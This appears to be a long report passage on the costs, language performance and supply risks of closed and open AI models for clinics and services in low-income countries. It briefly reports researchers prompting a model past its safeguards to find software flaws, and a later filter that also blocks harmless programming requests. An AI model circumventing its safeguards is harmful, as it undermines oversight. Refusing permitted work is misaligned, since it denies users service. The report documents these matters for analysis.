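The server is expensive here because the clinics barely use it. Their 40 million output tokens a month average 15 a second. If the server can write 1,000 tokens a second when many people use it at once, the clinics use only 1.5% of its capacity. At full load, the $1,960 would buy 2.6 billion output tokens at $0.75 per million, but at the clinics' volume each million costs $49, more than Astra's price. A hosting company avoids this by filling the same machine with requests from customers in many time zones.

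Growth in use may not make the server as cheap as the API. If the clinics ask all their questions during an eight-hour working day, 22 days a month, the server can run for at most 176 of the month's 730 hours. It would reach capacity at about 1.6 million requests, but it would need 2.8 million to match the cost of hosted Gemma 4. Further growth would require more servers, each costing more than the API bill it replaced. A language with a high r does not help, because the extra tokens raise the API bill and fill the server at the same rate.

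Some companies rent out servers by the hour. If the clinics switched theirs off outside working hours, the rent would fall to $352 and the break-even point against hosted Gemma 4 would fall to about 1.2 million requests, which one machine could handle. But midwives would have no AI assistant during night deliveries. A ministry could also share the server with schools, courts or a neighbouring country, as long as they needed it at different times.

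Phones sit idle too, but their owners have them for other reasons. If the health workers already carry phones with enough memory, using them costs only the $500 of support. If the network has to buy the memory, it pays $2.22 a month per worker to answer 200 questions that would cost under 6 cents on Luna. It might still pay the extra for reliability, since the phones work without a signal.

### Costs outside the formulas

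Getting an answer to the user can cost much more than producing it. If an operator charges one US cent per text message, sending 100,000 answers costs $8,000 in English (eight messages each) and $18,000 in Amharic script (eighteen each). Generating them with Luna would cost $28 in English and $189 in Amharic. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its GPT-Live voice model, so 100,000 two-minute conversations cost $10,000 before phone charges. People who can't read or don't own a smartphone depend on text messages or voice calls, so the poorest users can be the most expensive to reach.

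A service could reduce its voice bill by running an open speech-recognition model on its own computer and sending only text to the API. OpenAI charges 1.7 cents a minute for live transcription, so open weights could save a significant amount even if the main model stays closed.

People who use a model through an API have to buy data. The UN's Broadband Commission set a target for entry-level broadband to cost less than 2% of average monthly income. In a country at the top of the World Bank's low-income class, that limit is $1.96 a month, and rural people generally earn less than the average. Two hundred written questions use perhaps one or two megabytes, a tiny part of any data bundle. But someone without a bundle has to buy one before asking anything, while someone with an offline model needs one only for the first download.

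If a $6,000 machine is subject to 10% import duty and then 18% value-added tax, buying it costs $7,788, or $216 a month over three years. If it draws 500 watts all month and electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, power adds $73 a month. With the same $500 for staff, F comes to $789 a month. That is much less than the rented server, but still eleven times the bill for hosted Gemma 4 in English. This total excludes a spare machine, a battery for power cuts and a connection to the clinics.

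Renting a server nearby may not be possible. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered graphics processors. In most low-income countries, a rented server would be abroad, and the bill would probably be in dollars.

Being billed in dollars is a risk for anyone whose budget is in another currency. Somide calculates that a workload costing 900,000 naira a month in January 2024 cost 1.36 million by June 2026, a 51% rise due entirely to the exchange rate. Sarvam bills in rupees, which removes this risk for its Indian customers. Buying a machine or a phone outright fixes the exchange rate on the day of purchase, though the price of spare parts will depend on later rates.

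Some customers can afford an API but can't pay for it, because providers usually require an international card. In 2022 several Nigerian banks cut the amount customers could spend abroad on a naira card to $20 a month, too little to pay even the $28 Luna bill with one card. Some later blocked such payments completely, and banks began to lift the restrictions in 2025. A local company that resells API access and accepts mobile money or bank transfers can solve this, for a fee. Downloading open weights doesn't require a card, but renting a server to run them usually does.

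Engineers may be the hardest item to budget for. Dawan Africa (2026), in a commentary on cheap Chinese models, points out that setting up, adapting and monitoring a system takes no less work when the model's price falls. The $500 in the example pays for only part of one person's time. With a full-time engineer at $2,000 a month, the rented server would need 4.9 million requests to match hosted Gemma 4 on cost. A clinic using an API also needs someone to build and check its app, but the provider runs the machines.

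### Falling prices

The price of a given level of ability has dropped very fast. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes also cites research by Epoch AI, which found yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task.

Prices for cheap models fell again in 2026. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the prices for GPT-5.6 Luna before and after a cut in July. That cut would have lowered the clinics' English bill from $320 to $64, and GPT-6 Luna, the model's successor, would have lowered it to $28. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut the price of their strongest general models by only 20%, from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40. These models are still a serious expense for a poor country's health budget, even as the cheapest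 ones become almost free.

Cost estimates therefore soon become misleading. Somide calculated that a health service with 200,000 longer queries a month would pay $51,147 a year on GPT-5 in English and $376,678 in Amharic. On GPT-6 Luna, the English service would cost about $2,500 a year and the Amharic one, at Câmara's ratio of 6.76, about $17,000. The Amharic service would still cost several times more than the English one, but about a third of what the English service would have cost on GPT-5.

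Falling API prices also make buying hardware riskier. Each time the API price halves, the volume needed to break even doubles. If prices halved every year, a server that just breaks even today would need four times the traffic to do so in its third year. But prices may not keep falling, and a buyer who expects them to rise has more reason to own a server.

### Free plans, promotions and grants

A person who asks only occasional questions may pay nothing. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists the mid-range Terra model as available on the company's free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India, a lower-middle-income country, a free year of Go, which normally cost 399 rupees a month. The first of those free years were due to end in November 2026. At a November 2026 exchange rate, 399 rupees is about $4.20,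 roughly 75 times what a health worker's 200 questions would cost through Luna's API.

Free consumer plans are a poor basis for a public service. The company sets the limits and can change them, and a health ministry cannot connect its own guidelines, records and checks to hundreds of separate personal accounts.

API discounts also end. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price until November 30, 2026. A return to the earlier price would raise the clinics' bill for their English workload from $1,120 to $1,600. They could avoid the increase by switching to GPT-6.2 Sol, which would cost $560. But a medical service should test a new model before relying on it, which takes staff time on top of the listed price.

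A grant, such as the money from the Gates Foundation and OpenAI for health services in Rwanda, can pay for everything at first. When it ends, the service owes the full bill, and whether anyone local can pay it depends on choices made early in the project. A Hausa service would need $60 a month for the model on Luna but $4,816 on Astra, where it might have to move to a weaker model or close. Donated servers have a similar problem, because the weights stay on the machine for as long as it runs, but the engineer whose salary came from the grant may leave.

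### Are open weights cheaper?

Developers believe that open weights save money. Munga describes model choice in Africa as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency, and notes that open-weight models have no per-use fees. Dawan Africa reports that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, came within 1% of leading American systems on key tests at about a fifth of the price.

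That comparison sets a cheap open model against the most expensive closed ones. A fifth of the Astra bill is about $450, and OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Sol costs $560. Among the cheapest models, the closed Luna is cheaper in English than hosted Gemma 4 and slightly more expensive than hosted Llama 4. An open licence does not make a model cheaper to run. What a customer pays depends mostly on the size of the model, how busy the machines are and how much profit the seller takes.

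Which option is cheaper can depend on the language. In Amharic, hosted Llama 4 costs a third as much as Luna, almost entirely because Llama's tokenizer uses fewer tokens for Ethiopic script. In Odia, an Indian language, Arimbur and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chats a month would cost 283,600 rupees on GPT-4o and 5,100 on Sarvam 105B, a 55-fold difference. Sarvam's lower price per token accounts for a factor of about 16, and its tokenizer accounts for the remaining factor of 3.5. OpenAI could improve its tokenizer for these languages without publishing any weights, and it has already done so for Hindi.

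An open licence saves money more directly when a service needs its own version of a model. Fine-tuning Soroti University's diagnosis assistant, for example, would have cost less than $4 at the rent assumed above. A new project could not buy fine-tuning from OpenAI, which has closed it to new customers.

Open models may also hold down the price of closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI instead attributes its July cut to more efficient software, some of it written by its own model, which lowered the cost of serving users by 20%. A 20% saving could not by itself pay for an 80% price cut, so competition probably played a part. If so, a clinic that uses only Luna is saving money because other companies publish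 their weights.

The licence matters most if prices go up. If OpenAI raised Luna's prices back to the $1 and $6 it charged before July, a clinic network would have to pay $320 a month or rebuild its service around another model. A network using Gemma 4 could move the same model to another host.

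## How well models work in local languages and services

When asked in Acholi, a language of northern Uganda, how to apply for a passport, ChatGPT took the first word for a place name and tried to work out how many kilometres away it was. Sunflower, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, explained how to apply. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) print both answers in *Sunflower*. They work for Sunbird AI, the Ugandan organisation that made the model, and may well have chosen an example that favours it. But they also tested it in 31 Ugandan languages, where it translated better than the closed models of the time and did much worse on general knowledge.

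### Teaching a model a language

Developers first need to find enough text. Sunbird started with online text such as news articles and Bible translations, though some of the Bibles used archaic language. The team then scanned out-of-print books, textbooks and dictionaries, and collected proverbs and folklore from community archives. It also transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, Simba FM, using a speech recognition model it had fine-tuned for ten Ugandan languages. After removing duplicates, the team had about 750 million characters. For languages with very little text, it trained a separate translation model and used it to translate English sentences.

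Sunbird trained Sunflower in three stages. The first, continued pretraining, trained the model to predict each next token in the new text, as in its original training. Sunbird then fine-tuned it on roughly 3,000 examples of requests with good answers, most of them translations. After this second stage, Sunflower translated well but was a poor assistant, because it made up facts and sometimes repeated the same words endlessly. The third stage used pairs of good and bad answers to adjust the weights so that the good answers became more likely. One pair trained the model to call the king of Buganda the Kabaka, not the Mwami.

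The computing was cheap. Continued pretraining took eight hours on eight data-centre processors for the 32-billion-weight version, and six hours on four processors for the 14-billion-weight one. At the $2 an hour per rented processor assumed above, that is $128 and $48. Sunbird's processors may have cost more, and these sums leave out the later stages and any failed attempts. Even so, the team probably spent far more on collecting and translating text.

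To test the model, professional translators translated 100 English sentences, on subjects from obstetrics to bricklaying, into each of the 31 languages. Volunteers also tried to make the model fail, and found that it didn't understand slang and would answer questions about things that do not exist. When they wrote in Jopadhola, for which Sunbird had little text, the model sometimes replied in Acholi, a related language. Sunbird argues that a local team can spot such faults faster than a distant company that relies on contractors.

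Training a model on a new language can weaken abilities it already had. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training several open models on about 26 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. The table shows average scores in those languages for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, before and after the training.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B, before | After | Gemma 3 12B, before | After |
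|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 36.0 | 63.2 | 52.5 | 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 34.8 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics | 9.3 | 14.8 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| General knowledge | 33.6 | 35.9 | 48.2 | 48.5 |

Translation improved greatly, with the small model almost matching the large one, but general knowledge barely changed. When Yu and colleagues trained the larger model on ordinary text alone, its knowledge score fell to 46.7 and its mathematics score to 23.8. They recovered these losses by adding about a billion tokens each of code and mathematics, along with translated material on subjects such as health and science. The mathematics gain looks smaller when compared with Google's own instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 12B, which scored 36.5 without this additional training.

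Some languages don't have enough text for continued pretraining. About 23 million people speak Wolof, most of them in Senegal, a lower-middle-income country. Yet researchers at the telecoms company Orange could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof for *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026). Yu and colleagues had 92 million for Tswana, the smallest language in their collection, and 2.9 billion for Swahili. The Orange team therefore relied on fine-tuning. Nearly half of its 446,000 examples were public instructions and conversations translated with Google Translate. Two native speakers rated 50 translated sentences, giving them an average of 4.59 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof.

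To limit forgetting, the team also tried mixing the new model with the old one. Each weight in the mixture is an average of the two versions:

mixed weight = 0.4 × original weight + 0.6 × adapted weight

This costs almost nothing to compute, but it requires both sets of weights.

Both projects used closed services to build open models. Orange needed Google Translate, and Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate 324 million tokens of training text. Better closed models can therefore improve open ones in languages with little text of their own.

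Donors are now paying for more language data. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a programme tied to uses in health, farming and justice. In Malawi, a low-income country, the World Bank has started a project, with Gates Foundation support, to bring Chichewa into AI models (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). If such projects publish their data, OpenAI and Google can train on it as easily as Sunbird can, so paying for data doesn't commit a donor to either API access or open weights.

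### Adapted models against closed ones

Akera and colleagues scored translations with a measure called chrF, which compares short runs of letters in the model's translation with those in a human one. P is the share of the model's runs that also appear in the human version, and R is the share of the human version's runs that the model produced. In its usual form:

chrF = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

A score of 1 means the two texts match. Because the measure counts letters, a nearly correct word earns some credit. This is fairer to languages such as Luganda, where one long word can mean the same as an English phrase.

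The knowledge test, AfriMMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Its scores here are averages across Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Translation into English | Translation from English | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | open, adapted | 0.435 | 0.357 | 41.7% |
| Sunflower 14B | open, adapted | 0.419 | 0.366 | 35.6% |
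| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 0.408 | 0.301 | no figure |
| GPT-4o | closed | 0.354 | 0.235 | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | open, general | 0.308 | 0.237 | no figure |

Sunflower came first in 24 of the 31 languages. Sunbird's training more than doubled the average score of the underlying model, Qwen 3 32B, from 0.192 to 0.400 across both translation directions. Sunflower's lead over Gemini is less certain. On BLEU, an older measure that counts matching words and phrases, Gemini scored 7.8 when translating from English, and the two Sunflower models scored 7.6 and 7.9.

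GPT-4o was far ahead on knowledge. In Luganda, it answered 53% of the questions correctly, while Sunflower 32B answered 37%. The true gap may be somewhat different, because Akera and colleagues took GPT-4o's result from another study and had not tuned Sunflower for this kind of test. Still, the result fits what Yu and colleagues found. A few hours of training can teach a model to read Luganda, but a health worker asking about a drug interaction also needs the model to know about drugs.

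A developer could use Sunflower to translate a Luganda question into English, have a closed model answer it, and use Sunflower to translate the answer back. The service would also pay the closed model's API only for English tokens. But translation mistakes would accumulate. If each translation kept the essential meaning 90% of the time, both would do so only about 81% of the time, and dropping a "not" from medical advice is dangerous.

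All the closed models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra is several generations newer than GPT-4o and may well translate Ugandan languages better than Sunflower does. Sunbird's chief executive, quoted by China Media Project, says "the big tech will not cover these languages" because it would not be profitable. That may be right about official support, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to Sunflower at translating into English without any tuning for Uganda. It did worse at writing in the local languages, where local developers will probably keep their advantage longest.

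The results for Wolof are more favourable to adapted models. Lecorvé and colleagues tested their models on 63 tasks, including bank customers' requests, summaries of service calls and a company's frequently asked questions. They call their models with 8 and 14 billion weights competitive with much larger commercial systems. Orange evaluated its own models, but it included blind ratings by Wolof speakers, which automatic scores cannot replace. Its four tests of safety and ethics were all in English, so they don't show whether the models refuse harmful requests in Wolof.

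Very small models can also do well. *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that MORENA, a model Vambo AI trained from scratch for 12 African languages, beat larger models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on a language benchmark. MORENA has 1.5 billion weights, so a compressed copy would take up about 0.9 GB, small enough for many phones. But one benchmark is weak evidence that it would make a good assistant.

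Adaptation does not always help. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested models as tutors for English speakers learning African languages, and models adapted to African languages did worse than the ordinary models they were built from. One likely reason is that their training did not match the task, since a tutor has to explain an African language in English. A school that picks a model by its translation score could therefore end up with a worse tutor.

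Most languages have no adapted model, and in those languages closed models usually perform better than open ones. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) reviews results on tests that draw on the same sentences in up to 200 languages. African languages scored lowest on every model, and closed models tended to score higher than open ones. This may be because the companies behind closed models have more or better training data, but they don't publish enough about it for anyone to check.

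### From Qwen to Gemma

Sunbird's choice of base model is often cited in arguments about China and Africa. According to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), the developers also tried models from Meta and Google, and chose Qwen because it understood Ugandan languages better. Sunbird's published scores only partly support that explanation. Before adaptation, Gemma 3 27B had a higher chrF than Qwen 3 32B (0.227 against 0.192) but a lower BLEU (1.8 against 2.9), and neither model could really translate these languages.

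How much a model improves with further training may matter more than its initial ability in a language. Yu and colleagues found that a model's multilingual skill before this training was a poor guide to its results afterwards. Qwen 3 8B started with little support for African languages but became competitive with the larger Gemma 3 12B. It also kept more of its ability in languages such as English. Developers can only find out which model will work best by training several and comparing them, which open weights make possible.

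Sunbird turned to Gemma for newer work. Besides the reasons given earlier, Munga says that Gemma cost about the same to train as Qwen and that Sunbird could train it on speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. According to allAfrica, Sunflower's developers used a Google model for another project because Sunflower had produced answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions. Both accounts may be true. Sunbird still uses Qwen too, in a newer version of Sunflower built on Qwen 3.5. The text Sunbird collected works with either model family, so it will probably remain useful after the current models are replaced.

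Sunbird AI's *Sunflower Gemma4 E2B* describes a new preview model that takes text and speech in 69 languages. Its base, Gemma 4 E2B, needs a phone with about 8 GB of memory. The results vary greatly by language.

| Language | Translation score (chrF, both directions) | Words wrong when transcribing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.62 | 16% |
| Chichewa | 0.59 | 59% |
| Amharic | 0.47 | 33% |
| Luganda | 0.47 | 50% |
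| Acholi | 0.35 | 41% |
| Wolof | 0.22 | 53% |

Translation quality and speech recognition accuracy often differ for the same language. A Malawian who types in Chichewa would get a fairly good translation, but one who speaks to the model would find more than half the words transcribed wrongly. Luganda's 50% word error rate makes the transcripts seem worse than they are, because the model got only 17% of the letters wrong, and a single wrong letter makes even a long word count as an error. In Kwamba, the model added so many words that were not in the recordings that its error rate passed 100%.

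Sunbird advises users to have a speaker check the output in the weaker languages. This is sensible for a translation office but hard for a farmer alone with a phone. Buyers learn very little from a claim that a model "supports" 69 languages until they look up how well it handles the language they need.

Other Ugandan developers have chosen Gemma for phones. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* describes a model that runs inside a consumer app, and the model's developer says each answer costs close to zero. That is true only for users who already own a good enough phone, and Google has an obvious interest in promoting Gemma.

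### Adapting a model through an API

A developer can adapt a closed model to some extent without access to its weights. The easiest way is to put instructions, examples and extracts from local guidelines into the prompt. This works well when the model already handles the language but lacks information about how a particular service operates.

Customers can also fine-tune a model through an API. The customer uploads examples of questions and good answers, the provider trains a private version on its own computers, and the customer sends requests to that version. Sunbird could have done its second stage this way, with its 3,000 examples. Some providers have also accepted pairs of good and bad answers, like those in Sunbird's third stage. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use a clinic's forms, keep to a fixed format or choose the right tone.

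The customer usually can't have the provider continue pretraining the model on a large collection of raw text, which is how Sunflower learned most of its Ugandan languages. The customer also can't change the tokenizer, mix old and new weights as Orange did, or move the fine-tuned model onto a phone. If the provider retires the underlying model, the customer has to repeat the fine-tuning on another one, assuming the provider still sells fine-tuning. OpenAI no longer sells it to new customers.

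Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the developer means no harm. A provider that offers fine-tuning through its API can inspect the training examples and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. Developers who fine-tune open weights have to do these checks themselves.

For many services, how much control they need over the weights depends on the language they work in. A clinic whose staff write in English can probably get what it needs from a good prompt, while a service for Acholi speakers may need the weights, or a provider willing to adapt the model for it.

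### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians in Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, generally write their notes in English. Penda Health, a private clinic network, uses AI Consult, a tool that reads those notes through an API. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested it in a randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

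AI Consult is part of the clinics' online record system. As a clinician fills in the record, the system removes the patient's name and contact details and sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal and, if it detects a problem, advice on the diagnosis or treatment. This happens automatically, and clinicians can ignore the response. The developers adapted the tool to Kenya entirely through the prompt, which contains worked examples and directs the model towards national treatment guidelines.

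The trial involved 103 clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them access to AI Consult, while the other 51 used the ordinary record system. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

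Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI Consult reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, and its results make a benefit that large unlikely.

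The effect on clinicians' work was clearer. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may reflect better writing more than better care. AI Consult made no clear difference to whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

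Clinicians' responses to the red signals help to explain why better advice had so little visible effect. In a sample of 1,000 of these warnings, experts rated 92% as safe and appropriate and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified. A stronger model could reduce the share of unsafe or inappropriate warnings, but Penda would probably gain more by finding out why clinicians disregard good advice.

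An earlier study at Penda looked more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool needed to fit the clinicians' routine, and Penda had to actively encourage them to use it. The two studies are compatible because most primary care patients recover within two weeks even if the clinician makes a mistake. But a health ministry deciding what to buy should give more weight to the trial that followed patients.

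GPT-4o cost 4 cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, so the model may have saved more than it cost, but the 4 cents excludes the record system and the staff who maintain it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in running the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

Penda's clinics were busy city clinics with an online record system, regular audits and feedback for staff. A rural clinic might gain more from AI Consult because its care has more room to improve. It might just as easily gain nothing, because the connection fails or nobody keeps electronic notes. Penda's record system already needed the internet, so adding an API barely increased the clinics' dependence on their connection. A clinic with paper records would become dependent on the internet by adopting the same tool.

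### Schools, farms and customer service

Sunbird AI has built a tutor for schools that answers spoken questions in Ugandan languages. Its *sunbirdtutor gemma 4 e2b* describes training the tutor on about 600 million characters of text, then on recorded speech, and finally on questions from Uganda's primary school curriculum. Sunbird machine-translated the questions and had another model read them aloud. This is a cheap way to produce lessons in languages that have few. But unlike a synthetic voice, children mumble, mix languages and talk over each other, so the tutor needs testing in real classrooms before a school relies on it.

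The tutor's offline version takes up about 3.8 GB, too much for the 4 GB phones that many families could afford. A school would have to buy a few better devices to share, or run the tutor on a server.

Farm advice often has to reach people through speech. In northern Uganda, Sunbird and the non-profit Amara Hub built a service that lets farmers get and share information by talking in their own language. Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact* explains that the area has few agricultural advisers and poor internet, and that many farmers can't read well enough to use a text service. allAfrica reports that Sunflower also gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 languages.

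Amara Hub's service runs on speech and translation APIs from Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation that also publishes open models. Amara Hub therefore doesn't need to run the models itself, and people can use the service in local languages without a powerful phone. If Sunbird stopped offering the APIs, another company could host the models Sunbird has published.

Some companies use different models for different tasks. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses the Chinese open-weight model GLM for jobs such as sorting documents, extracting data and answering some customers, and Western models for complex or sensitive work. Orange is testing its Wolof models in internal customer-service pilots and hopes eventually to serve several million people. It wanted models small enough to run on its own equipment, partly because commercial APIs cost too much and partly because rules restrict where data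 may go.

These services show that developers can build tools that look useful with either API access or open weights. Testing whether the tools help farmers harvest more or children learn more requires a comparison group, as in the Kenyan trial.

### Does the route of access change the result?

The Kenyan trial compared a closed model with no model. It showed that an API can work in ordinary city clinics at a low price per patient, but not whether an open model would have done better or worse. Trials of offline tools wouldn't answer that question either if they compared the tool with ordinary care. The offline assistants described earlier have much weaker evidence, such as EaseHealth's five-day trial in Uganda, because they have had so little testing.

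Direct comparisons come from benchmarks. Akera and colleagues compared Sunflower with GPT-4o and Gemini on translation, Lecorvé and colleagues compared their Wolof models with commercial systems, and the phone-model tests described earlier compared small trained models with Claude Sonnet 5. These results favour adapted open models for narrow tasks and for languages that closed models handle badly. GPT-4o's lead on AfriMMLU favours closed models for questions that need wide knowledge. In all these benchmarks, every model receives the question and has time to answer, so the results don't account for failed connections, slow phones or clinicians who ignore advice.

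A field trial that compared the two routes on patients' health would have to be enormous. For a trial like Penda's, the standard calculation of the number of patients is roughly:

patients = 2 × 1.5 × 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)² ÷ 0.9

Here a and b are the failure rates in the two groups. The 1.5 allows for patients of the same clinician having similar results, the 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and the 0.9 allows for losing touch with a tenth of the patients. By this formula, a trial would need about 7,700 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and the Kenyan researchers aimed for 9,000. But two competent models would probably differ by much less. If treatment failed for 2.0% of patients with one model and 1.8% with the other, the trial would need about 240,000.

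Researchers could compare the quality of advice far more cheaply. AI Consult's instructions are already public, and Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised notes, GPT-4o's advice and the experts' ratings for the 2,000 visits they reviewed. Anyone could then give the same notes and instructions to an open model small enough to run on a clinic's server, and ask doctors to rate both sets of advice without telling them which model wrote which.

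Researchers would need to test reliability in the clinics themselves. Some clinics could use the API and others a local server, with the same screens and instructions, while the software recorded how often advice arrived before the patient left. Because connections fail far more often than treatments, a few weeks in rural clinics might be enough.

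## Who can cut off access and who controls the data

Even with a working internet connection, users can lose access to an AI service because a government or company abroad decides to cut it off. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two of the world's strongest AI models, and within hours their developer had turned both off for everyone. Four months earlier, an article on the national security site Lawfare (2026) had described many countries as building their own AI in case the US restricted access or used their dependence as leverage.

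Governments often call what they want AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI and make decisions about it without depending on another's permission. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes this as a niche concern that has become a widely shared priority. The word covers at least four things:

- continued supply, so that a model that works today still works next year
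- control of data, so that the clinic or its government decides who may read patients' details
- power to change the model, for example to teach it Acholi
- freedom to switch supplier without rebuilding the service

A service can give its users control over access, control over data, or the ability to switch providers without giving them all three. Nobody outside the clinic can turn off Aletheia, the Ugandan diagnosis assistant that runs on a laptop, or read what clinicians type into it. A clinic that uses OpenAI's API has neither protection, but if it sends only text and instructions, it could probably move to another company's model with a few days' work. A ministry that rents machines in its own capital from a foreign company may keep its data in the country and still lose the service if the company leaves.

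### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic, an American company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were built on the same model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

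On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable or Mythos models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that night that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still available.

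On June 26 the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable to users worldwide on July 1. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. The restored version has a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests.

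Anthropic argues that the order achieved little because, in its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. The order did not cover one of them, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if Anthropic is right, foreigners lost a useful American model but kept access to the ability that had worried the government.

The legal basis matters more to API users than the 18 days did. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if nobody received the underlying technology or source code. The June letter treated API access as an export. It relied partly on a rule meant to keep products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but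 applied it to every foreigner in the world. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not have had it already. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Lifting the order did not by itself settle the legal question, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

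The order is unlikely to have harmed many clinics, because Fable had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for a health service to test it and come to depend on it. The government was worried about hacking, so a cheap model that gives advice about fevers would be an odd target. But an order can be made for reasons unrelated to the people who lose access, and a health ministry in Malawi could hardly have planned for the dispute that may have led to this one. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

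If a provider went offline for 18 days once every three years, its service would be down 1.6% of the time, about as often as a good rural connection. But a bad connection usually affects one clinic for a few hours, while a shutdown affects every clinic at once for weeks. A shutdown is easier to prepare for, though, because the clinics still have a connection. A service that had already tested Opus 4.8, or another company's model, could switch to it the same evening and lose only some quality.

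Governments can also delay a model's release before anyone depends on it. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both companies disliked this case-by-case approach and wanted a fixed procedure for reviewing new models. A fixed procedure would also help foreign users anticipate restrictions, but neither company's proposal gives them a say.

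### Countries that providers leave out

AI companies publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. A clinic in a country not on a company's list cannot legitimately open an account, however good its internet connection.

US sanctions keep North Korea, a low-income country, off American providers' lists of supported countries. Sanctions don't explain every gap, because the lists differ. In 2025 Anthropic's list left out Afghanistan, Sudan, Yemen, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ethiopia. OpenAI's list that year included the last two, which together have more than 200 million people. Companies revise these lists, so a project should check the current one before choosing a model and again before expanding into a neighbouring country.

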